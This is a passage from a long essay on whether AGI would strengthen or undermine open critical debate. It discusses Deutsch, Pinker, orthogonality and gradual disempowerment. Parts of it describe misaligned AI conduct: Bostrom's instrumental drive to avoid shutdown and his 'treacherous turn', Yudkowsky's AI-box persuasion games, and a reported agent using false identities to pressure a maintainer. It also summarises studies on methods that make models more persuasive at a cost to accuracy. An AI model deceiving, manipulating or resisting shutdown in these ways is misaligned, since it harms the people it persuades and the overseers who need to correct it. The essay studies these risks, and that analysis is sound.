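The claim about computers is much better established than the claim about understanding. A patient clerk could carry out by hand every operation that a language model uses to translate Chinese into Japanese, and learn neither language. Deutsch gave a milder example in an interview with the software company Sana, *David Deutsch* (2025). He said he could follow Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, line by line and prove that it works, but had no intuition of why it works. He might get that intuition one day. Being able to check the algorithm is enough for many purposes, but criticising an idea usually takes more than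 being able to check it.

Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people, saying that more than a fifth of Americans fall in the lowest band of a national literacy survey and can't perform tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is their software, meaning their ideas, interests and culture. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When his own relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

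Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that researchers can't control for everything. Adults might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share, and treat them in ways that affect their scores. That is possible, but Deutsch had no evidence for any such trait, and Patel's explanation that genes affect mental ability is simpler.

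For public debate, why someone can't understand a proposal matters less than how long it would take them to understand it. Someone who would need ten years of study to understand an AGI's proposal for the tax system can't criticise it before next month's vote. Universality, even if true, implies only that the person could understand it eventually.

### Speed and copies

Deutsch thinks the fear that AGIs will outpace people by running on better hardware is a fallacy, because the same hardware will speed up human thought. He told Sana that a fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and a human can have a fast computer too. Faster thinking wouldn't speed up all work. An astronomer who needs three years of satellite data would still have to wait three years, but a pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would get ten times as much thinking done.

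A person using a fast computer still reads and weighs ideas at human speed. Matching an AGI's speed would require speeding up the brain itself, and nobody has a way to do that. If an AGI thought a thousand times as fast as people, and people needed twenty years to catch up, it would do the equivalent of 20,000 years of thinking in the meantime. These numbers are invented, but any long gap would matter. In a live argument, the AGI could answer an objection at once and raise a hundred new points before its critic had finished reading.

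Sana's interviewers, Joel Hellermark and Gustav Söderström, asked Deutsch whether a billion minds as good as his would be a massive advantage for humanity. Deutsch said that two such minds might be. He argued that an AGI would own the computer it ran on and would have to buy another before it could copy itself, and the copy would then want the same job. He cited the economic law of comparative advantage, which holds that people gain by specialising in what they do relatively well, and inferred that an exact clone adds almost nothing.

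This is one of his weaker replies. Two identical bakers bake twice as many loaves as one, and identical thinkers could likewise work on separate problems and would soon stop being identical. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker suggested that creativity may by its nature produce different results from the same inputs, and Deutsch agreed.

The point about property assumes that society has already recognised the AGI as a person, so it fails where it is most needed. An owner who thought of the AGI as software would copy it as freely as any other program. Anthropic ran hundreds of agents in its enzyme search without considering whether the agents could pay for the hardware. Copies would also share any fault in the original. Human children who become dangerous mostly do so one at a time, so Deutsch's figure of one in 100 million, even if correct, is little guide to a population copied from a few originals.

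### Whether a general intelligence can have fixed goals

Pinker accepted that a creative machine should be free to draw on any kind of knowledge. Deutsch had argued for this in Walker's dialogue by imagining a machine built in 1900 to work out how to meet the demand for electricity in 2000. Nobody at the time would have guessed that the answer involved uranium, so a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker asked why freedom to think about anything should require freedom to *want* anything. A machine could look for a cure or compose a melody without craving independence. Slaveholders falsely claimed that their slaves were content, but the same claim might be true of a machine whose designers gave it different desires.

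Deutsch said he wouldn't call such a machine general. He argued that a creative system needs values it can change, and gave the example of the machine of 1900, which would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy. If its values were fixed, it would eventually reach a dead end.

The example seems to help Pinker more than Deutsch. Steam and solar energy are both ways to produce electricity, and a machine could keep changing its mind about which to use while still wanting only electricity. Deutsch would have a better case where new knowledge puts the goal itself in doubt. Suppose engineers in 1850 had built a machine to rid London of miasma, the bad air that many doctors then blamed for cholera. Once it discovered that dirty water spread the disease, it would have to decide whether its goal was clean air or healthy Londoners, and its instructions wouldn't settle the question.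 A general intelligence would meet many problems like this, so nobody could write down a goal that it would never have to interpret, and it might interpret the goal in a way that people hated.

The mathematician Olle Häggström took the opposite side in *Here Be Dragons* (2016), drawing on work by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. On their theory, a highly intelligent system would usually protect its final goal, because it would judge any proposed replacement by the goal it already had. A machine built to want paper clips would avoid coming to prefer poetry, because it would then make fewer paper clips. It would do so even if it was very good at criticising its own methods.

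Deutsch's position implies that a machine with such a blind spot would eventually fail at a problem that required it to examine what the blind spot hid. That could take a long time, and the machine might do enormous damage first. Calling it an AI instead of an AGI wouldn't make it safer. Humans, the only general intelligences that both sides recognise, provide mixed evidence. People abandon ambitions and religions that once ruled their lives, but few argue themselves out of minding pain or wanting company.

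Some AGI researchers side with Deutsch on this point. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Ben Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading". He thought a superintelligence could well become compassionate even if it started out nasty, but admitted that he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't quite managed. Shapira answered that two parties who share a world can conflict simply because one gets what it wants at the other's expense. Reasonable parties can conflict in this way too, and open societies have ways of settling such conflicts, which work best when neither side can simply take what it wants.

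### What children bring to their upbringing

One objection to Deutsch's comparison with raising a child is that children are not born blank. Pinker said in Walker's dialogue that even newborns try to focus on faces and respond to human voices, and that young children learn language by working out what a speaker probably intends. He added that separated twins tend to be alike, even in their political outlook. Children also feel pain, get lonely and depend on adults for years, which gives them reasons to care what other people think. An AGI might have none of these traits, and could understand morality in every detail, as an anthropologist might understand a foreign ritual, without feeling bound by it.

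Deutsch thinks creativity explains more of what people do than genes or environment. He told Patel that genes may supply some of a person's software, but that this software can still change. If he is right, an AGI with poor starting values could improve, but it could also get worse despite excellent starting values and a loving upbringing.

He has a better answer in his argument about love. If whatever makes people care about each other is a computation, then an AGI could have it too. But somebody would first have to discover what it is and build it in. This would be more like the design work Pinker recommends than like raising a child in a decent home.

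Pinker would avoid the problem by building tools. He sees no reason for one machine to both fly people across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery when specialised machines do each job better. Deutsch replied that washing machines once had custom circuits and now contain general-purpose computers, because it became cheaper to program a universal machine than to design a special one. His point suggests that companies may build general systems without having decided they want a new kind of person.

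People might also build a thinking machine without noticing. Pinker doubted that anyone could establish whether a machine has feelings. Deutsch said that any machine with general intelligence would have them. He argued that if a machine could do the same computations as a brain and feel nothing, the brain's feelings would have to come from something beyond physics. Pinker replied that feelings might depend on the physical material of the brain. Even if Deutsch is right, someone would still have to decide which machines have general intelligence.

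Deutsch offers no test for recognising an AGI. A judge who talks to a program can be fooled, and he points out that an exam in disobedience would have to give extra credit for not turning up. He shares Turing's expectation that people will know an AGI when they see one. That is a weak safeguard, given that he considers a slave revolt the most plausible way for AGI to end in disaster. People failed for centuries to recognise the claims of human slaves, and slaveholders profited from that failure.

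### Today's models and the mathematics of 2026

Deutsch doesn't regard language models as a step towards AGI. The summary of Deutsch and Siskin's undated talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* gives his view that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He does like the models, and told Sana that he writes perhaps twice as fast with their help. He expects them to go much further in what he called a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of the direction that leads to AGI. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists him as discussing the "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm" on 30 July 2026.

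Hellermark asked Deutsch what would be a sign that AGI was coming. Deutsch said the sign would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not anything in a machine, and that a program written to fit the theory would be an AGI. Three weeks after Sana published the interview, Deutsch met Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at an event that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own*.

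The two answers are consistent if people would learn from a theory that AGI was coming, and from a performance like GPT-8's that it had arrived. But Deutsch accepted Altman's test, and so allowed that a company might build AGI by improving GPTs, without a theory of intelligence. A model's story about itself would also need careful checking, since today's models can produce a fluent account of almost any choice.

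Mathematical work by an OpenAI model bears on the first half of that test. In September 2026 the company reported that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of the model's manuscripts. Many mathematicians have criticised the Navier–Stokes claim. OpenAI trains its leading models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Deutsch had written that a stream of external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI, as it is to human creativity.

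If even some of the major results hold up, they seem to count against Deutsch's view. A mathematician guesses that some intermediate result will help, tries to prove it, finds a counterexample and guesses again, which is a clear case of conjecture and criticism. Deutsch himself treated pure mathematics as thinking when he said faster hardware would let mathematicians do more of it. The rewards specify what counts as success, but they evidently leave a program free to find routes its designers never considered. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Deutsch's ideas to argue that language models only remix what exists. A correct proof that had eluded experts for decades is hard to describe that way, unless human mathematicians only remix too.

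Deutsch has a good answer, however. He claimed that training towards a fixed objective couldn't produce an AGI. He never denied that it could produce superhuman results, and he recommended it for chess. A famous open problem has already been stated exactly, and people have already decided that it is worth solving. He told Sana that most of life isn't like that, and gave the example of a gardener, who works out what the garden should be while working on it.

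The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, defends a similar distinction. He accepts that computers working in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, can make discoveries that people could not. In the 1980s a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but Collins points out that it worked from data that already fitted them. Scientists first have to separate data from noise and agree on what counts as data. He argues that they need a community that can invent new language for problems nobody foresaw to do this.

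Rewards are also hard to supply when the right answer takes centuries to confirm. The introduction to Patel's interview *Michael Nielsen* describes how Athenians rejected Aristarchus's theory that the Earth orbits the sun because the stars did not appear to shift. Astronomers first measured the shift in 1838, some 2,000 years later. People had accepted the theory long before then, so they must have had other ways of telling that it was the better explanation. Nobody knows how to turn all of those ways into a score for training a machine. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had similar trouble judging which objections to their own research mattered.

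These replies preserve Deutsch's claim about AGI, but they make it hard for him to separate thinking from mindless work. His example of mindless work with a well-defined objective was adding 357 to 753, which can be done by a procedure that is certain to finish. An open problem in mathematics has no such procedure. He had told Pinker that when he works on an unsolved problem in physics he isn't running an algorithm in the strict sense, because he might solve it, fail, or decide that it has no solution. The same is true of a program looking for a new proof. If that program still isn't thinking, the difference must be who chose the problem, and The Decoder reports that Deutsch does now say human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

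On that definition, a system could do most of the intellectual work of a research department, or win most public arguments, without being a person. Deutsch's argument that AGIs would come to value an open society depends on their being persons with a stake in it. A system that argues very well for aims its owner has chosen has no such stake, and raising it well would not give it one.

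## The arguments that machines would override or displace human reasoning

An AI system with no stake in an open society might still argue in public for as long as arguing served its goals. Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to develop the argument that machines would override human reasoning, expect that a far more capable system would eventually have quicker ways to achieve its goals. Other writers expect displacement, in which people lose their place in debate without any conflict.

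### Why a superior system need not answer its critics

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on the orthogonality thesis, which implies that people cannot infer a system's goals from its abilities. He added that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips can both do more with extra computers, energy and money, and neither can do anything once it is switched off. People may try to switch off a system if they object to its plans, and they use resources that it could use, so it would have a reason to get them out of the way even without any hostility. Yudkowsky makes the same point by saying that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because it could use their atoms for something else.

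Such a system could still follow an argument. Suppose its goal is to build a dam. If an engineer says the dam will crack, the system takes the warning into account, because a cracked dam would not serve its goal. If the people of the valley say they don't want to lose their homes, it uses their objection only to estimate how much trouble they are likely to cause. It takes criticism of its methods seriously but treats criticism of its goal only as information about the critics. Open critical debate requires that both kinds of criticism be able to change minds.

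The system could also use argument purely as a means to power. Bostrom counted social manipulation among the abilities that might let a machine gain power. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it no longer needs anyone's consent. While cooperating, it might answer every objection carefully and even truthfully, because people give more freedom to a system they trust. Years of courteous debate would then be weak evidence of its later behavior.

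In 2002 Yudkowsky tried a small version of this. He played an AI confined to a computer and talked by text with volunteers who were sure no argument could persuade them to release it. The first two both let him out. He later played three more games for money and won one. He has never published the transcripts, so nobody else can say what worked. The volunteers had little to lose by giving in, but the results suggest people overestimate how well they would resist a determined arguer.

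In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project, who refused. False identities are especially damaging to debate because they make one party's wish look like the independent opinion of several people.

The override argument depends most on how large the gap in power becomes between one AI system and everyone else, including other AI systems. If no system gets far enough ahead to ignore the rest, conflicting goals would lead to politics more often than to one system overriding the others. Persuasion experiments measure one part of that gap for today's models, but not its military, economic or technical parts.

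*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that species and human groups with conflicting goals have frequently settled into arrangements that fall short of catastrophe, and that there is no reason to expect different odds between humans and AGI. Many of those arrangements lasted because each side could hurt the other or had something the other wanted, which may not be true between people and a system that far surpasses them. Even if the essay is right about catastrophe, people's objections could still count for nothing, just as chimpanzees have long shared a planet with people but have no say in where people build roads.

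### Results that arrive without reasons

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Henry Kissinger (2018), the former US secretary of state, feared that people could lose their judgement even if machines were not hostile. Enlightenment thinkers had asked people to test traditional beliefs by reason. Kissinger wrote that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas, which a new technology, the printing press, helped to spread. He thought AI had reversed this order, because the powerful technology had come first and still lacked a philosophy to guide it.

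Two of his three main worries were that AI would misread its instructions and that it would change how people think. He noted that people had played Go partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life, whereas the machine played only to win. People who merely accepted its results might lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

His remaining worry, and the one most relevant to debate, was that an AI might reach the right answer but be unable to explain it in terms people could understand. He imagined asking a driverless car why it had chosen to hit one person instead of another. It might honestly answer that it didn't know, or that the questioner wouldn't understand. He wrote that a society that relied on such answers might be "no longer able to interpret the world" in terms meaningful to its members.

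Machines would override or displace human reasoning only if they gave good results without reasons people could understand, and people followed the results anyway. Kissinger asked whether people could learn AlphaGo's unprecedented moves. This has turned out better than he feared, because professional players learned some of them and went on to find new moves of their own.

The technology has also changed since 2018, and language models will now give reasons for almost anything, though those reasons may not describe what produced the answer. A politician can similarly give a respectable argument for a decision made on other grounds. This matters less in open debate, because critics can examine the argument whatever the politician's motives were. It matters more when the stated reasons don't settle the question and people have to trust the judgement behind them.

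People have also long accepted some results without knowing the reasons for them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, which was sensible because they could see whether it worked. Popper's severe tests need a prediction that might fail, and an unexplained recommendation can provide one as well as a transparent theory can. But nobody can run a trial of whether to start a particular war. Kissinger's worry is most convincing for decisions like that, which he spent his career on.

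Having too many arguments to read can hinder debate as much as having too few. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts contain many arguments, and a computer can check any of their proofs written in a suitable formal language. But someone still has to read a proof to learn why the result is true, and machines can write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

The problem would remain even if people made the final decisions. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it obeyed them. A minister who had to choose between ten plans she did not understand would have no reason of her own to prefer one, even though she had the authority to decide.

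The philosopher Yuk Hui rejected Kissinger's diagnosis in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), arguing that modern technology embodies a form of reason and so continues the Enlightenment. He also thought Kissinger had overlooked the political side of the Enlightenment, which European powers spread through colonisation as well as books. Hui hopes for several traditions of technology, rooted in different places, instead of a single worldwide course.

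This only partly answers Kissinger, who cared about people reasoning for themselves. A country that left all its planning to flawless machines might continue the Enlightenment in Hui's sense while its citizens never had to give one another a reason. Hui's case for several traditions is more helpful, because if different societies built systems on different assumptions, the answers would sometimes conflict, and people could compare and argue about them.

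### Being cared for without mattering

A milder fear is that machines would look after people well but have no need of their opinions, treating them like the pampered pets that Levy described. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a lasting version of this "permanent disempowerment", in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way to regain it. People could still hold formal authority in this situation, for example if a parliament voted on every bill but passed whatever a model had drafted.

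In research, the fear of displacement would apply to a mathematician if a machine had already settled every conjecture she made. She could still study, teach and enjoy the proofs, but her objections would never help anyone find a mistake.

If machines displaced human reasoning, the harm would depend on whether taking part in inquiry is worth much to people who can't affect the result. Chess suggests it can be, since people still play, study and argue about positions even though no human has been able to match the best programs for many years. Mill believed that people who never have to defend a belief lose their understanding of what it means, so debate could benefit its participants even if a machine could already give the correct answer.

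Chess players can hold tournaments without machines, where human moves decide who wins. People can't set up a separate, human-only version of tax policy. If a machine sets taxes regardless of what people say, they can still debate taxes for enjoyment, but the debate won't affect what anyone pays.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that an AI with the right values could handle many difficult problems better. People might then have more effective control over their situation, and refusing to hand decisions over could be "a grave mistake".

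Handing a decision to someone more capable can get people more of what they want, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate rather than doing it himself. But the patient can ask for a second opinion, change surgeons or sue, and other surgeons can criticise the operation. The case for handing decisions to machines is much weaker if people can't take them back, which is the second condition in the definition of permanent disempowerment. People also need some way to discover that they should take a decision back, and public criticism has been one of the main ways they find out.

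### How people could lose influence over culture

In the best-known version of the displacement argument, machines could displace human reasoning without seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

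They cite oil states as a partial example. A government funded by oil needs less from its citizens than one funded by taxes, and is often less responsive to them. If machines did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, many more governments would be in that position.

Their account of culture draws on evolutionary theory. Ideas, customs and stories compete for people's attention and memory. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, and others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now all of them have needed people to carry them, so an idea that helped its carriers had an advantage, and one that ruined its carriers tended to disappear with them. People also guide culture on purpose, through education, moderation and critical discussion.

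Displacement would begin with AI-written stories, songs and analysis. These could replace much human work without being better than the best of it, because they cost less and can be tailored to each person. In discussing the economy, Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. A student who thinks AI will soon write most history has less reason to spend years becoming a historian, so the number of human historians could fall before machines are any good at history.

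Machines would also affect which works reach people. Once AI systems recommend, interpret and summarise most of what people read, ideas that the systems handle easily would have an advantage. Writers may start to write for these systems, as many already do for social media recommendation algorithms.

Kulveit and colleagues find an early example in Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the reports became part of the text that later models learned from. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, will adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is real but small, because people spread the conversations they found funny or alarming, and what spread still depended largely on human taste.

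Machines could also speed up selection by trying thousands of versions of a slogan or conspiracy theory to see which spreads best. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and crude propaganda bots, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to developing antibodies. They might have much less time to learn to recognise the next deception.

AI systems would then take the place of human company. They can offer unlimited patience, affection, tutoring and advice, which most people can't get from their friends. As more people use AI to communicate, those who don't are increasingly at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues compare their position to dealing with the legal system without a lawyer.

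By this stage culture would depend much less on people, so there would be less pressure for it to benefit them. In the past, an ideology that killed or impoverished its followers would run out of them. If AI systems could sustain such an ideology, it might do far more harm before it died out.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gentler outcome, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. In some ways those cultures are livelier than ever, with new tools for making art and passing on knowledge, but they have little influence over the states around them. Human culture as a whole might similarly flourish in a world shaped mostly by machines.

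The argument assumes that culture has stayed tolerable in large part because it depends on people. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China without destroying the families that practised it, then largely died out within a few decades after reformers campaigned against it. Deliberate criticism was evidently a much faster way to end a harmful custom than competition between groups. If this is typical, people could still correct a culture full of machine-made work, provided that they went on arguing and others listened, so losing critical debate would be far more dangerous than losing human songwriting.

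### Memetic capture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a short workshop paper with no new data, helps to separate these changes. It uses the term "memetic capture" for a process in which AI agents gradually take over how communities "produce, select, transmit, and contest" ideas and customs. Culture then no longer mainly serves people, and they no longer recognise what has happened.

Sahoo distinguishes three mechanisms: production displacement, in which machines make the works that people read, watch and hear; selection displacement, in which they determine which works reach whom; and participation displacement, in which they become the partners with whom people form and test their opinions. He considers participation displacement the most profound.

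Suppose a model writes the articles about a disputed new tram line and an algorithm determines who sees them. Residents can still meet, compare what they have read and notice that the articles contradict the council's budget. Now suppose human reporters write excellent articles, but each resident discusses them only with a chatbot. Nobody hears from the shopkeeper whose street the works will close for a year, and nobody has to answer her. The chatbot could mention shopkeepers in general, but she can add details it lacks and refuse to drop the subject.

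Sahoo's most ambitious claim is that cultural displacement keeps people from noticing it. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but culture shapes what they want, so they may experience cultural drift as a change in their own tastes. He concludes that governments should act before the process begins, because the public may never ask them to.

The danger of this argument is that contentment starts to count as evidence of capture, in which case nothing could count against it. Sahoo partly avoids this by proposing an index of human influence with four parts, for production, selection, participation and diversity. The participation part is the share of social time that people spend with other people:

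*P* = *H* / (*H* + *A*),

where *H* is time spent with people and *A* is time spent with AI.

Under this formula, a person's score can fall even when the machine has displaced nobody. Someone who spends nine hours a week talking with people and one hour with a chatbot scores 0.9. If she adds five hours with the chatbot and still spends nine with people, her score falls to 0.6, even if she uses the extra hours to prepare for a public meeting. None of the four parts measures whether a challenge can still change anyone's mind, although contesting ideas is part of Sahoo's definition.

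### What users' conversations reveal

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people notice. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or decisions that depend on their values. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

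Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were concentrated in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships and health. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word, or called someone the user knew "toxic". Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

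Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to others. This fits Sahoo's claim that people may welcome what displaces them. But some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". So at least some people can tell afterwards that a machine has replaced their judgement.

The study measured risks to individuals in single conversations and had no data on what most users did next. A culture could also change a great deal even if each conversation were harmless. More capable systems might give fewer false answers and so distort users' view of reality less often, but better advice would give people a stronger reason to stop forming their own judgements.

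Sharma and colleagues add a step to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. People will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. A columnist who lets a model choose her opinions can publish more than one who works out her own. If readers don't mind, columns that express nobody's considered view could crowd out the rest, even though humans would still be the named authors.

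A related worry is that people could lose skills such as critical thinking and decision-making and so become more like machines, as Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks*. Sahoo argues similarly elsewhere that people would delegate to AGI, lose the ability to do without it and finally be unable to resist. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats lost ability as part of the cause but differs from Sahoo on when the decline begins. The timing matters because people whose judgement has already declined are poorly placed to decide what to delegate.

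### Whether people would resist

Jedlička's main criticism of the displacement case, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that it can make people seem passive. He says the feedback loops in such scenarios only make matters worse, whereas new technologies have repeatedly provoked organised opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He also points to recent protests against AI, including hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and industrial action by American screenwriters.

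Jedlička expects displaced workers to include many skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. He expects countries with different institutions to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI, possibly before it exists.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that those who resist tend to lose to competitors who don't. A newspaper that insists on human reporters has higher costs than its rivals, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its neighbours. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising. Jedlička's example of the Luddites is awkward here, since he admits that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived.

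Jedlička still identifies a real gap, because resistance that tends to lose could still succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong it would have to be. But successful resistance might not save open debate. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", and two such camps could argue a great deal without learning anything from each other.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the simpler objection that people could deal with the problems as they appear. A gradual process would leave time to react once the danger was obvious, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might not. The essay's rough guess is that such gradual problems are ten times less likely than catastrophes from extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI. The objection works well for harms with visible signs, such as falling wages, but less well for the decline of debate, because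 debate is how a society recognises a problem and decides what to do about it.

Others object that people would still own the machines. The podcaster Rob Wiblin put this to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointing out that the profits from AI labour would then go to humans. This is a serious reply about the economy, at least for people who own something, though Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich while losing their say in economic decisions. Ownership helps less in culture. A shareholder in a company whose machines write the news gets a dividend, but he helps decide what is true only if he reads the news critically and someone responds when he objects.

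Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even while every system does what its owner asks. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve this problem. It would make the worst outcomes less likely, but the owner of a news site may not want to correct a model that fills the site with whatever sells.

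Government action has risks of its own. Sahoo proposes giving citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, binding powers over cultural uses of AI, and requiring advance approval for new kinds of use. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with the power to protect culture from AI also gains power over what citizens may say and hear. An assembly that could forbid an AI debate partner because it might change local values could also forbid one that made a good case for an unpopular view. Sahoo accepts that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and suggests rotating membership and transparency as partial protection.

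### Tools that leave people with less need of each other

Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on competition, which pushes people to adopt AI even if they don't want to. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay based on a talk to a general audience, describes a danger that doesn't require such pressure. It argues that the greatest effects of AI will come from superintelligent tools that serve people "too well" and so weaken their dependence on one another. It rejects the picture of AI as an alien species that threatens human survival, and says that people with the usual worries about misinformation, privacy and bias underestimate how much AI will change.

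People often listen to those they disagree with because they need them. A manager hears out an engineer she dislikes because nobody else understands the pump. Neighbours who will want to borrow each other's ladders have a reason to keep an argument civil, and a politician who needs votes has a reason to find out what voters think. One could argue that if AI can fix the pump, supply the ladder and win the election, people will have much less reason to listen to each other, even if nobody manipulates them or restricts what they can say.

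The premise is that people listen to each other because they need each other. But dependence can also keep people quiet. In nineteenth-century Britain, landlords could pressure tenants who voted against their wishes, which was one reason Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872. An employee who could live comfortably without her job would find it easier to tell her employer he was wrong. Tools that made people independent might therefore lead to more honest criticism but leave fewer people with a practical reason to listen to it.

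People also want things from each other that a tool may be unable to provide. Retired scholars with secure pensions still write furious replies to reviews because they care what other scholars think of them. A machine could praise them as often as they liked, but many people would value its praise less if they knew it would praise anyone. It is much less certain that people who had grown up with AI companions would still feel this way.

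Glen Weyl thinks designers can avoid making AI a substitute for other people. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, he wants institutions in which human and machine intelligence "circulate together", and tools that help communities think together. Such a tool might answer a resident's question about a tram line and then put her in touch with a local shopkeeper. These tools are possible, but using them takes more effort than using a chatbot that only answers questions. People who find talking to the shopkeeper tiresome may prefer the chatbot, and a company that wants to please its customers would have a reason to offer it.

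## Whether an AI advocate moves people towards the truth

A very persuasive AI would improve open critical debate if it could win people over only when it had the better reasons, but if it could persuade them of anything, its owner could choose what they believed. Since 2024 researchers have tested language models on tens of thousands of people to find out which of these is closer to the truth. In most of these experiments a person rates a belief, talks by text with a model instructed to change it, and then rates the belief again.

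### How far a conversation moves opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The later version in *Science* gives the same main results.

Persuasion here means the percentage-point change in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could shifted opinion by 8.3 points. A conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

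The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive, and checked what each did to the accuracy of its claims:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Up among models with identical later training, no clear pattern among companies' own models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
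| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, −10 to −14 for GPT-4.5 |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | Not reported |

The two versions of GPT-4o were apparently the same size and differed in their post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. This difference affected persuasiveness more than twice as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent and prompting by as much as 27 per cent.

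One post-training method trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. So even if the big companies strictly limited their best models, a group with little money could still build a strong persuader.

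Tailoring arguments to the listener made surprisingly little difference, given how many people fear that AI will exploit each voter's weaknesses. No method of personalisation added more than one point. However, the models were given only the listener's opening view, the reasons for it and a few facts such as age and party. Personalisation might work better for a chatbot with access to years of someone's private conversations.

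The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to fill the conversation with information. Models told to do this shifted opinion by 10.6 points. Models told to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those simply told to persuade.

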